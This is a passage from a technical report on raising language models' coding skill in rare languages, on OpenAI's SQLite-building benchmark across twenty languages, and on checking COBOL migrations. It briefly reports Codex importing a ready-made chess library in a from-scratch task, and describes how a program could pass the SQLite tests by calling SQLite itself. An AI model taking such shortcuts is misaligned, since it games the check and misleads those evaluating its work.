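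The table gives the percentage of 161 exercises each model solved at the first attempt, with the best prompt and the best form of fine-tuning for that model. GitHub Copilot is a commercial coding assistant that the researchers could not fine-tune.

| Model | Language | Unaided | Best prompt | Best fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Coder 1B | R | 13.9 | 14.1 | 16.7 |
| DeepSeek Coder 1B | Racket | 7.0 | 8.4 | 18.4 |
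| DeepSeek Coder 7B | R | 29.6 | 32.1 | 26.4 |
| DeepSeek Coder 7B | Racket | 20.4 | 24.6 | 31.7 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | R | 30.2 | 38.3 | 25.8 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | Racket | 32.5 | 36.3 | 28.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | R | 32.7 | 41.1 | Not possible |
| GitHub Copilot | Racket | 24.3 | 27.1 | Not possible |

A better prompt helped the smallest model only a little, while fine-tuning helped it a good deal. Fine-tuning made the 33B model worse. The researchers suggest that a small model can't make use of a long, complicated prompt, and that about 40,000 examples are too few to properly adjust the many parameters of a large model.

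The explanation for small models is plausible, but the one for large models conflicts with the MultiPL-T results. Cassano and colleagues fine-tuned a 33B DeepSeek Coder on essentially the same Racket data, and its score rose from 23.3% to 36.6%. They also improved Code Llama 70B. But they used the base version of DeepSeek Coder, which only continues text, while Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota used the instruct version, which had also been trained to follow requests. Fine-tuning may have damaged some of what the instruct version learned from that extra training.

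In their later work on Gleam and MoonBit, Giagnorio and colleagues got around this problem. They trained a base model on the small amount of public code and documentation in each language, about 28 million tokens for Gleam and 14 million for MoonBit. Its success rate on the hardest exercises rose from near zero to about 15%. They then subtracted the original base model's parameters from those of its instruct version and added the difference to the newly trained model. This let the model follow instructions without separate instruction training, and its success rate passed 25%. Existing code was useful here, unlike in the StarCoderBase experiment, probably because most of it was new to the model.

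The same researchers tested prompts that included either five similar functions in the target language or relevant passages from the manual. The functions gave better results in 15 of 24 comparisons and reduced syntax errors by about 15%, against 9% for the manual. In the 2025 experiments, the list of conversion rules was the least useful addition. Models seem to learn more from example code than from descriptions of the language, though a capable model can benefit a lot from a good description, as GPT-5 did from the Cangjie grammar summary.

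### Showing the model its compiler errors

*Compiler-Guided Inference-Time Adaptation* (Li and Krishnamachari, 2026) compared the help GPT-5 got from a manual, which covers the whole language, with the help it got from compiler errors, which point to particular mistakes in a program. The test used 56 Idris exercises from Exercism, a website for practising programming. With one attempt and no help, GPT-5 solved 22. It did far better on the versions in other languages, solving 45 of 50 in Python and 35 of 47 in Erlang.

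The researchers then tried several kinds of help separately on the unsolved exercises. The website's reports of failed tests brought the total solved to 27, whether GPT-5 had one round of corrections or five. A guide GPT-5 wrote to its own common mistakes brought the total to 30, and the official Idris manual brought it to 34. In the last experiment, a script compiled each program and sent any errors back to GPT-5. Once the program compiled, the script ran the tests and sent back any failures. With up to 20 rounds of this, GPT-5 solved 54 of the 56 exercises.

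On the harder exercises, GPT-5 used most rounds to get the program to compile and needed few more to pass the tests. The most common identifiable errors were undefined names and ambiguous ones. Type mismatches were rare, even though Idris is known for its demanding type system. GPT-5 could evidently solve most of the problems but had learned too little Idris to write the solutions. On the two exercises it never solved, each repair caused new errors elsewhere.

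The total of 54 is hard to compare with the others because the compiler loop also gave GPT-5 many more attempts. Li and Krishnamachari did not test 20 rounds of revision without error messages. They acknowledge that GPT-5 may have seen some of the solutions in training, since Exercism is public. The loop also showed GPT-5 the tests it had failed, so they were not hidden.

Dau, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *COBOLAssist*, included the missing comparison in a study of COBOL. They used the 146 exercises in COBOLEval and the free GnuCOBOL compiler. When a program failed to compile, their software sent the code and the error messages back to the model and asked for a corrected version, up to three times. In a separate run, the model revised its work without seeing any error messages. The results for GPT-4o were:

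| Condition | Programs that compiled | Programs that passed their tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 41.8% | 16.4% |
| Revision without compiler errors | 54.8% | 20.5% |
| Revision with compiler errors | 95.9% | 29.5% |

The error messages therefore helped far more than extra attempts alone. The share of programs that compiled rose by 54 percentage points, but the share that passed rose by only 13, so roughly one in four of the newly compiling programs was correct. That fraction was even smaller for mAInframer, the version of Code Llama that COBOLEval's makers had trained on COBOL. When GPT-4o repaired its programs, the share that compiled rose from 74.7% to 97.9%, but the share that passed rose only from 10.3% to 11.7%.

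Many of the errors came from patterns that work in other languages. In one program, the model wrote the remainder operation as "WS-N MOD 2", but COBOL requires "FUNCTION MOD(WS-N 2)". In another, it declared the section for data shared between programs twice, which COBOL forbids. Compiler messages were useful for fixing wrong data types and undeclared names because they gave the exact line. They were less useful for a missing END-IF, which closes a conditional block, because the compiler may report the error many lines after where the END-IF belongs.

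Dau and colleagues stopped the loop as soon as a program compiled, whereas Li and Krishnamachari also tested their programs. This probably explains part of the gap between the two results, and GPT-5 is also a much stronger model than GPT-4o. The languages matter too, because the Idris compiler rejects many programs that a COBOL compiler would accept. For instance, a COBOL program that copies a five-digit number into a three-digit field will compile but lose the first two digits when it runs, an error that only a test of the result would catch.

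Current coding agents routinely run compilers and tests, so they already use a version of this method. *Adapting Language Models for Low-Resource Programming Languages* compared document retrieval, agent designs, tool calling and feedback, and also found that tool calling was particularly effective. Tool calling lets a model run other software, such as a compiler, and receive the result.

### What each method needs

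| Method | What it needs | Main cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating tested code | Tested code in a richer language, a test translator, a compiler or interpreter, and a model that sometimes translates correctly | Generating and testing millions of candidates, then training | Languages the model has never seen; the resulting code may be unidiomatic |
| Rewarding correct output | Problems with known inputs and outputs, and a compiler or interpreter | Training, with about 150,000 programs to run in one experiment | Models that almost never succeed; programs whose results are hard to check |
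| Examples and documentation | A manual or a few good examples | Extra tokens in every request | Small models; anything the documentation leaves out |
| Compiler errors | A compiler, plus tests to catch wrong answers | Several requests for each program | Programs that compile but give wrong answers |

All four methods are feasible for ordinary COBOL exercises. They are harder to apply to a bank's own system, which may depend on mainframe software and on in-house conventions that appear in no manual. However, if the bank can build a safe copy of the old program's environment, it can run the program there to find the correct output for any input. Reinforcement learning and compiler loops both need this kind of test.

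The methods can also work together. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues used written advice to start reinforcement learning. A model trained on a language should need fewer rounds of fixing compiler errors when it later uses that language.

### Which methods fit OpenAI's results

OpenAI has disclosed little about how it trained the models, so any account of its methods is inference. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards best fits the available evidence. OpenAI named reinforcement learning as one cause of GPT-6 Astra's progress, and its SQLite test checks a program's output automatically, as this kind of training would. OpenAI could build similar problems for training and use them in every language for which it has a compiler.

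The similar gains across languages also suggest a cause that does not depend much on the language. According to IT之家, GPT-6 Astra scored 61.2 percentage points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in COBOL, 62.1 in Fortran and 61.9 in Visual Basic. These languages have very different amounts of public code, so the gains would probably have varied more if OpenAI had simply found more code for each. Reinforcement learning on shared problems could produce such even gains, but so could a general improvement in planning and debugging large programs. Three of the 20 languages are too few to determine the cause.

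Translated training data could also have contributed to the improvement. Today's models translate code far better than StarCoderBase did, so OpenAI could produce many more correct translations with the same effort. But the gains from MultiPL-T were mostly smaller in the 70B model than in the 15B one, so translated data is less likely to be the main cause in a much larger model.

Better prompts are the least likely explanation, because OpenAI attributes the gains to its models. Feedback from compiler errors may well have contributed to the scores, since a database engine is too large for a model to get right in one attempt. But that feedback would explain the difference between the two models only if GPT-6 Astra uses it better or had more rounds of it.

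The COBOL migration test needs a different explanation. Engadget lists its target languages as C++, Java, Kotlin, Python and Rust, all of which have plenty of public code. Yet IT之家 reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 5.4%, against 86.6% for GPT-6.1 Sol at low reasoning effort. The older model could certainly write Python and Java, so it must have struggled to understand the COBOL or to reproduce its behaviour exactly. Training a model to write COBOL might help it understand the language. A reward for matching the original program's output would address both problems.

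Outside researchers could narrow down the explanation for the SQLite scores by adding to MultiLangBench a language that appeared after the models' training data ends. If GPT-6 Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol with the same manual and compiler, the improvement would have to come from general skill or better use of feedback, because neither model could have trained on the language. If the gap mostly disappeared, training on the languages in OpenAI's test would be the likelier cause.

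## The SQLite test: building a database engine in twenty languages

In MultiLangBench, a model writes an SQLite-compatible database engine from scratch in each of 20 languages. According to TuttoTech's *OpenAI vuole aiutare le banche ad abbandonare COBOL* (2026), OpenAI gives each program a starting database and a query in SQL, the standard database language, and compares the program's answer with SQLite's. A model's pass rate in a language is the share of these tests its program gets right.

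Few coding benchmarks combine a large program with many languages. Acher and Jézéquel compare 15 earlier benchmarks and studies with their own work on chess engines. Four of the 15 cover more than ten languages, but they use single functions, small tasks or questions about what a piece of code does. The only whole system on the list is a compiler that AI agents wrote for Anthropic, only in Rust. The test was whether Linux would start when built with that compiler.

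### What the model has to build

Even for a simple query, such as one that lists all customers in Leeds, largest balance first, the engine has to break the SQL text into its parts, find the right table, check every row against the condition, work out the values to show and sort the results. Other queries combine two tables, or group rows and add up each group. According to TuttoTech, the model also has to organise the source code, keep track of the program's state, handle errors and add features without breaking existing ones.

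For a sense of scale, the SQLite-like engine described in the LessWrong post *building sqlite with a small swarm* has about 19,000 lines of Rust, written by Claude, Codex and Gemini. It includes a log for recovering data after a crash, which a test of query results might never use.

Press accounts of OpenAI's post name only four of the 20 languages: COBOL, Fortran, OCaml and Visual Basic. They don't give the number of tests, the time limit or the tools available to the model. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI e COBOL* reports that the material OpenAI is publishing on GitHub includes the test configuration, the test suite and the results for each language.

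How OpenAI enforces the rule about starting from scratch is worth checking. Python's standard library includes a module for using SQLite, so a Python program could pass every test in a few lines by sending the query to that module. Other languages have similar add-on libraries. A fair test has to block these shortcuts and keep SQLite itself off the machine where the model's program runs. Codex took a similar shortcut in one of Acher and Jézéquel's sessions, when it imported a ready-made chess library.

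### Why one reference implementation is enough

Differential testing means giving two programs the same input and comparing their outputs. MultiLangBench uses SQLite as the reference implementation, the program whose output counts as correct. The tests contain only data and SQL, so they work for an engine written in any language, without the test translators that MultiPL-E needed.

A tester can also generate a new query, run it in SQLite and record the result, instead of working out the right answer by hand. A test file in Docs.rs' *graphitesql 0.0.3*, a small Rust database library, loads the same data into the library's engine and into SQLite, runs a large set of generated queries through both and requires identical output.

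*About Sqllogictest* describes a related method used by SQLite's developers, in which a program runs the same queries on several database engines and compares the results. If two engines disagree in that test, either could be wrong, but in MultiLangBench SQLite's answer is correct by definition, even where SQLite behaves oddly. For example, dividing the word "three" by 2 gives 0 in SQLite, so a compatible engine should also give 0.

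The test needs a single reference because database engines disagree so often that a test accepting any reasonable answer would be very hard to grade. Zhong and Rigger (2024) studied the test suites of SQLite, MySQL, PostgreSQL and DuckDB in *Understanding and Reusing Test Suites* and found that the same query usually gives inconsistent results on different engines, and sometimes on one engine with different settings. Possible causes include differences in decimal precision and in how engines execute queries.

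### A worked example

Suppose a table called t has one column, a, declared as INTEGER. Someone stores three values in it: the number 1, the marker NULL, which stands for a missing value, and the text '3'. The query is:

`SELECT a/2 FROM t ORDER BY a`

It asks for half of each value, in the order of the original values. SQLite returns NULL, 0, 1, and four rules produce that answer:

- The column is declared INTEGER and the text '3' looks like a whole number, so SQLite converts it to the number 3 when it stores it.
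- NULL sorts before every number, so the order is NULL, 1, 3.
- Any calculation with NULL gives NULL.
- Dividing one whole number by another drops the fraction, so 1/2 is 0 and 3/2 is 1.

The other three engines in Zhong and Rigger's study all give different answers to this query with their default settings.

| Engine | Answer | Difference from SQLite |
|---|---|---|
| SQLite | NULL, 0, 1 | None |
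| PostgreSQL | 0, 1, NULL | Sorts NULL last |
| MySQL | NULL, 0.5000, 1.5000 | Keeps the fraction |
| DuckDB | 0.5, 1.5, NULL | Keeps the fraction and sorts NULL last |

A model that remembers SQL in general but not SQLite in particular could easily produce any of the last three.

The likely mistakes also depend on the programming language. In Python, the ordinary division sign gives 0.5, and sorting a list that mixes numbers with None, Python's marker for a missing value, stops the program with an error. Python's other division operator, //, gives the right answers here but rounds down, so −3 divided by 2 gives −2, whereas SQLite gives −1. Whole-number division in Fortran and OCaml works like SQLite's. But an ordinary Fortran or COBOL number cannot represent a missing value, so the engine must keep a separate flag beside each value. If the model leaves out the flag and stores 0 instead,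 the answer becomes 0, 0, 1.

One query can also miss a fault. An engine that wrongly keeps '3' as text, sorts text after numbers and converts text to a number only for division would still return NULL, 0, 1. If the table also contained the text '10', the engine would return NULL, 0, 5, 1 instead of the correct NULL, 0, 1, 5, because '10' comes before '3' in text order. A useful test suite therefore needs many queries that test the same rule in different ways.

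The Rust engine in *building sqlite with a small swarm* had a fault of this kind. It passed 282 tests, all written by AI, but a commenter pointed out that joining NULL to "hello" gave "NULLhello", whereas SQLite returns NULL. A model that misunderstands a rule may write the same misunderstanding into both the program and its tests. Comparing the program's results with those of the real SQLite avoids that problem, provided that some query depends on the rule.

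### The scores

Playtech's *GPT-6.1 Sol face un salt uriaș în programare* gives the results for OCaml and the other three named languages. The row for the other 16 languages is calculated from the published averages.

| Language | GPT-5.6 Sol (% of tests passed) | GPT-6 Astra (% of tests passed) | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| COBOL | 10.9 | 72.1 | 61.2 |
| Fortran | 21.4 | 83.5 | 62.1 |
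| OCaml | 25.6 | 85.8 | 60.2 |
| Visual Basic | 27.5 | 89.4 | 61.9 |
| Average of the other 16 | 28.2 | 88.6 | 60.4 |
| Average of all 20 | 26.8 | 87.4 | 60.6 |

GPT-6 Astra passed more than 83% of the tests in every language except COBOL, so Fortran must be near the bottom of the remaining 19. Visual Basic is slightly above the overall average. The Visual Basic tested is probably Visual Basic .NET, whose free compiler runs on Linux. If so, the score is weak evidence of how well the model would handle desktop programs from the 1990s.

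GPT-6 Luna, the cheap model, averaged 40.3%, higher than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI estimates Luna's API cost at $0.77 per sample, 78% less than GPT-5.6 Sol's $3.48. If a sample is one attempt to build the engine in one language, as seems likely, one attempt in each of the 20 languages would cost about $15 with Luna and $70 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The press accounts give no cost for Astra, which scored 87.4%.

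These costs are low for a program of this size, and well below the typical cost of Acher and Jézéquel's chess engines. Token prices differ between the two projects, but OpenAI's sessions were probably much shorter. Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol might have passed more tests with a larger budget.

The accounts give reasoning effort levels for the COBOL migration scores but not for the SQLite scores. OpenAI compared the old and new models at the same low setting in the migration test, and it may have matched the settings in the SQLite test too. If it didn't, some of the gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra comes from the difference in reasoning effort. OpenAI's published scores cover only its own models. Vals AI, which tests many companies' models, has a benchmark for translating code between languages, but this is a different task from writing a database engine.

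### Knowing the language and building the engine

A high score requires skill in both the programming language and building a database engine. Most of the improvement seems to come from better engine-building. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged only 28.2% in the 16 unnamed languages, almost the same as its score in Visual Basic. If weakness in particular languages had been its main problem, it should have scored much higher in the well-known ones.

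This argument depends on some of the 16 being well known. TuttoTech reports gains in all the languages, including those less common in modern software, which implies that others are common. If all 20 have little public code, the languages themselves could explain the low average. The per-language results on GitHub should settle this. A high score for GPT-5.6 Sol in Python or Java, if either is included, would count strongly against the argument.

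COBOL's score has improved more than its position relative to the other languages. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 15.9 percentage points lower in COBOL than its overall average, and Astra scores 15.3 points lower. As a share of the overall average, the COBOL score rose from 41% to 82%, but Astra fails more than twice as many tests in COBOL as it does on average (27.9% against 12.6%). The scores therefore support OpenAI's claim that its models write COBOL far better than before, but they don't show that the models now write it about as well as other languages.

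A database engine is also an unusual thing to write in COBOL. COBOL programmers mostly write programs that read records, apply business rules and produce reports, which the language supports well. They rarely need to parse a query of unknown length or build a search tree. Astra may well do better on ordinary COBOL business programs than the 72.1% it scored here. Fortran, which is made for numerical work, is similarly ill-suited to the task.

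The same worry applies to the benchmark as a whole, because its 20 tasks are not independent. A model can use the same plan for an SQLite engine in every language, so the quality of that plan affects all 20 results. Testing a second program, such as a payroll system or a spreadsheet, would show how much of the improvement carries over beyond SQLite.

There are still good reasons to use a single program. If each language had its own task, nobody could tell whether COBOL's low score came from COBOL or from a harder assignment. A database engine also involves many kinds of programming, including text processing, sorting and arithmetic. Acher and Jézéquel defend their own design by arguing that one successful session proves an agent can build a certain program in a certain language. They are right, but one session doesn't show how often the agent would succeed. To measure that, OpenAI would need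 to run each language several times and report how much the scores vary.

### A program the models have studied

SQLite's source code, manual and many of its tests are public. Zhong and Rigger note that sqllogictest, the suite for SQLite's comparison program, has millions of SQL statements. OpenAI's models very probably saw much of this material in training, so memorization might account for much of a high score.

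Memorization can't be the whole explanation. SQLite is written in C, and a model that had memorized the C code perfectly would still have to express it in COBOL, which handles memory and text quite differently. GPT-5.6 Sol was presumably trained on the same material, yet it passed only about a quarter of the tests. Familiarity with SQLite even makes the comparison more useful, because if every model has learned what SQLite should do, differences in the scores depend more on how well each one can write the program.

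The result is harder to apply to a private system, which no model has studied in this way. Researchers could measure the effect of familiarity by altering SQLite, for example so that NULL sorts last and division keeps its fractions. They would describe the changes to the model and grade its program against the altered version. This version would require no more programming skill than the original, but a model relying on memory would fail the tests that depend on the changed rules and pass the others.

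Because MultiLangBench's tests are public, models trained after October 2026 may also have seen them. LiveCodeBench, the Python benchmark that Ivanova and colleagues extended to other languages, deals with this problem by constantly adding new contest problems and filtering them by release date. MultiLangBench would be easier to renew, because a tester can generate as many new queries as needed and run them in SQLite to get the answers. New queries would catch a program that relied on known answers, but not a model that had memorised a complete engine posted online.

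### What an 87% pass rate means

MultiLangBench gives partial credit, unlike the COBOL migration test, in which a program must pass every test to count. Astra's average of 87.4% means its engines gave a wrong answer, or none, on about one test in eight. Engadget rounds the score for engines written in COBOL to 72%, which means they failed more than one test in four. An engine with that many failures would need a lot of repair before anyone could use it for real work.

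How bad this is depends on how the failures are distributed. Suppose one test in eight requires grouping rows, and an engine handles everything except grouping. It scores 87.5%, and a user can rely on it for any query without grouping. Another engine might get the same score because a fault in how it compares numbers spoils one query in eight more or less at random. A user can't trust any of its answers, and an application that sent it ten queries would get ten correct answers only about a quarter of the time. A breakdown of the failures by SQL feature would distinguish these two engines, but the average pass rate does not.

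Partial credit makes sense for comparing models. If OpenAI had counted only perfect engines, both models might have scored close to zero, hiding a large difference between them. Partial credit also allows the benchmark to measure progress in COBOL long before any model writes a perfect COBOL engine. It would help to also know the number of languages in which Astra passed every test, which could be anything from none to several.

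What even a perfect score would show depends on how thorough the tests are. A commenter on *building sqlite with a small swarm* suggested that it may take about 9,200 tests before a person has trouble finding a mistake by hand. The programmer Simon Willison relied on a test suite of that size when porting JustHTML, a library for reading web pages. SQLite's own tests number in the millions, and according to the same commenter, its developers also run about a billion automatically altered tests a day. The commenter thought a proof of concept needed far fewer, which seems a reasonable standard for MultiLangBench too.

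Comparing answers also leaves out much of what makes a database useful. SQLite's developers say that sqllogictest doesn't test speed, disk and memory use, transactions, or what happens when several users work at once. A transaction is a group of changes that must all succeed or all fail, such as taking money from one account and adding it to another. An engine that would lose half of such a transfer in a power cut could still answer every test query correctly, because the test never cuts the power. MultiLangBench may include some checks on speed or transactions, but its basic method of comparing query results doesn't require them. These gaps matter little for judging programming skill, since the engines aren't meant to replace SQLite, but they would matter a great deal if someone took the score as a measure of production quality.

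### Starting with an empty folder

In MultiLangBench, the model starts with no code and chooses the program's structure and names itself. It never has to work out why someone else wrote a piece of code a certain way, whereas most professional programmers spend their time changing programs that other people wrote.

Benchmarks that start with existing code tend to leave out low-resource languages. SWE-bench Multilingual, for example, has 300 tasks from 42 real software projects. In each task, a model has to make a change that the project's developers once made. The nine languages are C, C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, TypeScript, PHP, Ruby and Rust, all widely used. When the benchmark came out, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 43% of the tasks, compared with 63% on the related SWE-bench Verified, which uses only Python. That model is now very old, but the result suggests that less familiar languages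 add difficulty when working on existing code. A COBOL version would be hard to build because few COBOL projects are public.

MultiLangBench tests one part of maintenance, because after a few thousand lines the model is working on an existing program, even if it wrote that program itself. Adding grouping can break sorting, and the tests will catch that. OpenAI says that earlier models sometimes lost track of the original request or earlier constraints when a user sent new instructions, and that Astra is better at keeping to them. If Astra is also better at remembering its own earlier decisions, that could explain some of its lead on a long job like this one.

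But a model's own recent code is much easier to work on than someone else's, because it usually follows one plan and the model may have notes on why it made each choice. IT之家 lists only the SQLite and COBOL migration evaluations, so OpenAI's post has no separate test of maintaining a large existing codebase in these languages. The migration test is closer to that work because the model starts from an existing COBOL program.

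## What it means for a migrated COBOL program to behave the same

A behaviour-preserving migration rewrites a program in another language so that its observable results stay the same. *COBOL to Java and Newspapers Still Get Delivered* (De Marco, Iancu and Asinofsky, 2018) describes how the New York Times moved its home-delivery system from COBOL to Java under this standard. Given the same input, the new system had to produce the same output as the old one. That output included files, database changes and messages to other systems, as well as what appeared on a screen. The old system had run since 1979 and had grown to more than two million lines.

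Compiling is a much weaker standard than behaving the same. *COBOL-Coder* (2026) reports on two models trained specially for COBOL. For each model, 97.9% of the Java translations compiled, but only 81% for one and 84% for the other passed their tests. Errors also add up over a whole program. *Quality Evaluation of COBOL to Java Code Transformation* (Froimovich, Gal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program with ten paragraphs, COBOL's term for named blocks of code. If a model translates each paragraph with 90% accuracy, the whole program has about a one-in-three chance of being correct.

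Translated code can also look equivalent to the original and be wrong. *IRONPROOF* (Blain, 2026) gives the example of a simplified tax program that applies a 24% rate to incomes up to and including 191,950 and 32% to incomes above that. The Python translation uses "less than" instead of "less than or equal to", a one-character difference that a reviewer could easily miss. The two programs agree on almost every income, but at exactly 191,950 the COBOL program calculates a tax of 46,068 and the Python program 61,424.

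A migrated program can behave exactly like the original and still not do what the business wants. For example, if the tax rates in the COBOL program are out of date, a perfect migration will copy them into Python.

### Whether to keep a bug

On the first day of the New York Times' new system, a subscriber complained of having received no newspaper for 147 days. The program that calculated the refund had a field that could hold at most 99 days, so the Java version stopped with an error and a critical overnight job failed. When the team tried the same case on the mainframe, the COBOL version truncated the number and calculated the wrong credit, but it kept running.

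The main reason to preserve a bug is that other systems may depend on it. Suppose an interest program always drops fractions of a cent, and an accounting program elsewhere is written to allow for the shortfall. Correcting the first program would make the second report an error every night. An organisation often can't rule out such a dependency. The New York Times system sent out more than 3,500 data files and reports a day, and De Marco and colleagues did not know who all the recipients were.

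In *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration* (2026), Ferenczi, Docherty and colleagues at American Express call such faults "broken-as-usual". They recommend reproducing the old behaviour first and improving the program later. They acknowledge that matching the old behaviour shows that the new program is compatible with the old one, not that it is correct. Blain argues that when a number can outgrow its field, the migration should expose the problem instead of silently copying it.

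A team migrating a COBOL program can list every bug it finds, reproduce them all in the new program and fix them afterwards as separate changes. If it fixes bugs during the migration, it can no longer tell whether a difference between the two programs is an improvement or a translation error. A bug that is too harmful to keep, such as one that overcharges customers, is best fixed in the COBOL program before the migration, so that the two programs can still be compared.

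### How COBOL stores data

COBOL programmers declare a variable with a PICTURE clause, usually shortened to PIC, which gives its exact size. PIC X(20) holds 20 characters of text. PIC 9(5)V99 holds a number with five digits before the decimal point and two after it. The V marks where the point goes but takes up no space, so the program stores 19.99 as the digits 0001999. Numbers like this, with a set number of decimal places, are called fixed-point decimals.

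In COBOL, a number too large for its field loses its leading digits, whereas an ordinary Java or Python number would keep them. A calculation that overflows its field may instead leave the old value unchanged, depending on the compiler and on how the programmer wrote the statement. A translator therefore has to reproduce the field limits as well as the formulas.

Packed decimals, which COBOL calls COMP-3, save space by storing two digits in each byte except the last, which holds one digit and the sign (IBM, *Formats for numeric data*). A seven-digit field holding 19.99 therefore takes four bytes instead of seven. When a file moves from an IBM mainframe to Linux, its text must be converted from the EBCDIC encoding to ASCII or one of its successors, but its packed numbers must stay as they are. A converter that treats the whole record as text will corrupt the amounts. De Marco and colleagues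 had to develop special software for such files, which slowed the work and introduced new errors.

REDEFINES gives the same bytes of storage two or more descriptions:

```
05 PAYMENT-DATA  PIC X(8).
05 DUE-DATE      REDEFINES PAYMENT-DATA PIC 9(8).
```

COBOL's REDEFINES clause gives the same bytes more than one name, so a program can treat eight bytes as text or as a date, perhaps depending on the type of record. Writing to one name also changes the other. Java has no direct equivalent, and a translator that creates two independent variables will break this link. REDEFINES also complicates databases. When the New York Times team gave each layout of a file its own table, one file became 97 tables, and reading through it was very slow.

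A file status code records the result of a COBOL program's last file operation. In Micro Focus' *Appendix C*, 10 means the end of the file was reached, 22 means a duplicate key, and 23 means no record has the requested key. A missing record is often routine. For example, a program may look up a customer's discount and charge the full price if it gets a 23. A Java version that treats the missing record as an error will stop, and one that ignores the code may apply the previous customer's discount.

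File status codes also vary between versions of COBOL. In Micro Focus' comparison, opening an optional file that doesn't exist gives 05 under the 1985 standard, 00 under the 1974 standard and 10 under IBM's rules. IBM's *Corrective action for file status codes* says that the codes of IBM's older and newer compilers don't correspond one to one.

Character order is easier to overlook. EBCDIC puts lower-case letters first, then capitals, then digits, while ASCII puts digits first, then capitals, then lower-case letters. A mainframe therefore sorts account A100 before account 1000, and a Linux program normally does the opposite. This may be harmless in a printed report, but a program that matches two sorted files by reading them side by side can skip records if one file is still in EBCDIC order.

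### A rounding example

A shop sells an item for $19.99 in a place where sales tax is 7.25%. The exact tax is 19.99 × 0.0725 = 1.449275, but the field for it has only two decimal places:

```
01 PRICE  PIC 9(5)V99  VALUE 19.99.
01 RATE   PIC V9(4)    VALUE .0725.
01 TAX    PIC 9(5)V99.

COMPUTE TAX = PRICE * RATE            *> stores 1.44
COMPUTE TAX ROUNDED = PRICE * RATE    *> stores 1.45
```

COBOL drops the extra digits unless the programmer writes ROUNDED. With that word, according to Micro Focus' *ROUNDED Option*, it increases the last digit it keeps by one if the next digit is 5 or more. Python can reproduce both results with its exact decimal type, but the translator has to choose the rule:

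```
from decimal import Decimal, ROUND_DOWN, ROUND_HALF_UP

cent = Decimal("0.01")
tax = Decimal("19.99") * Decimal("0.0725")   # 1.449275
tax.quantize(cent, ROUND_DOWN)               # 1.44
tax.quantize(cent, ROUND_HALF_UP)            # 1.45
```

Leaving out the rounding rule is also risky. By default, Python rounds an exact half to the nearest even digit, so 0.125 becomes 0.12, whereas COBOL's ROUNDED gives 0.13.

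If the discarded fractions are evenly spread between zero and one cent, truncation loses half a cent per transaction on average, or about $5,000 over a million transactions. Rounding errors go in both directions and largely cancel out, so the rounded total will typically be within about $3 of the exact one. A translator who rounds where the COBOL program truncated will therefore change about half the amounts by one cent each and raise the total by about $5,000.

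Real prices are not evenly spread. If all million sales were at $19.99, truncation would give a total $9,275 below the exact tax, and the two rules' totals would differ by $10,000.

Binary floating point can also introduce errors. Most languages use it for numbers with a fractional part, as Micro Focus notes, and it is less accurate than COBOL's other number types because it can't represent most decimal fractions exactly. In Python, 19.99 * 100 gives 1998.9999999999998, so a program that converts the price to whole cents this way and drops the fraction gets 1998, one cent too few. The error affects only some values. A test of the tax calculation at that price would pass, because multiplying 19.99 by 0.0725 in floating point and truncating to whole cents still gives the correct 1.44.

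Using exact decimals everywhere can also be wrong, because COBOL programs sometimes use floating point. IBM's *Intermediate results and arithmetic precision* explains that its compiler switches to floating point for calculations with a fractional exponent, such as converting an annual interest rate to a monthly one.

The compiler and its settings can also change the answer. In another Micro Focus example, one statement stores 7.7 + 1 in both a whole-number field and a floating-point field. The whole-number field receives 9 under some dialect settings and 8 under others. IBM's *PH64935* describes a fault, fixed in 2025, that made newer versions of IBM's COBOL return 1573.6375999999999999 where version 4.2 returned 1573.6376. The reference for a migration therefore includes the old program's compiler and settings as well as its source code.

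### Checking with real data

The most direct check is differential testing, which runs the new program on real inputs recorded from the old one and compares the outputs. It works only if the recordings cover enough cases. Most components of the New York Times system had too few tests, so the team spent a lot of time working out inputs and outputs. Testing took 70% to 80% of the project's time, and the project finished a year late.

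Parallel running extends the comparison over days or weeks. The New York Times team ran the old and new overnight jobs side by side on test data that changed daily. This let them check date-dependent calculations and confirm that the new system could correctly process its own output from the day before.

Both methods miss whatever doesn't happen during the test. Recordings from March, for example, contain no year-end processing, and the New York Times tests didn't include a complaint about 147 days without a newspaper. Some failures also have little to do with any one program's results. After the new system went live, the scheduler started two jobs at once that wrote to the same file and corrupted it. On two other occasions, jobs that had worked well on the mainframe locked the new database for hours. Even so, De Marco and colleagues describe the system as quite stable over its first eight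 months.

### Generated tests and the Locksmith Loop

Generated tests can cover cases that are missing from the recordings. Testers often measure how thorough these tests are by branch coverage, the share of a program's possible decision outcomes that occur during testing. An IF statement has two outcomes, so tests in which its condition is always true cover only one of them.

The Locksmith Loop is the method that Ferenczi and colleagues developed to raise branch coverage while comparing a COBOL program with its Java translation. It works as follows:

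1. Software prepares a COBOL version that runs on an ordinary computer, with simulated files, databases and outside programs. A rule-based translator produces the Java version.
2. Six search algorithms try combinations of inputs and simulated responses to reach new branches. One tries every pair of values, for example, while another favours values that have opened new branches before.
3. When two rounds in a row find nothing new, an AI agent proposes a way to force the program into a paragraph that the search couldn't reach. The software makes the same change to both versions, and keeps it only if coverage rises and the two still agree.
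4. The search starts again from the newly opened code.

For each test, the software compares which paragraphs ran in the COBOL and Java versions, the sequence of outside operations and the final values of the variables. If the versions differ, the agent can fix the translator instead of patching the Java by hand, so the fix applies wherever the same pattern occurs.

On a production-like program of 4,114 lines, the tests covered 397 of 432 branches (91.9%), and the two versions agreed on all 166 tests. Coverage was 96.8% on a public program of 430 lines but 74.0% on another of 924 lines. All six algorithms stopped gaining coverage at almost the same point, which suggests that the programs' structure, rather than a poor choice of algorithm, prevented further gains.

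Of the 166 tests, 105 came from the stage that altered both programs to force paragraphs to run. These tests are weaker evidence than the others. They show that the two versions of a paragraph agree when forced to run, possibly with values the paragraph would never receive in normal use, but they don't test how the original program would reach it.

Tests can cover every branch of a program and still miss a simple error. In Blain's tax program, incomes of 30,000, 75,000, 150,000 and 200,000 cover all four tax brackets, but the correct and faulty versions give the same result for each income. Only a test at the exact limit of a bracket reveals the difference.

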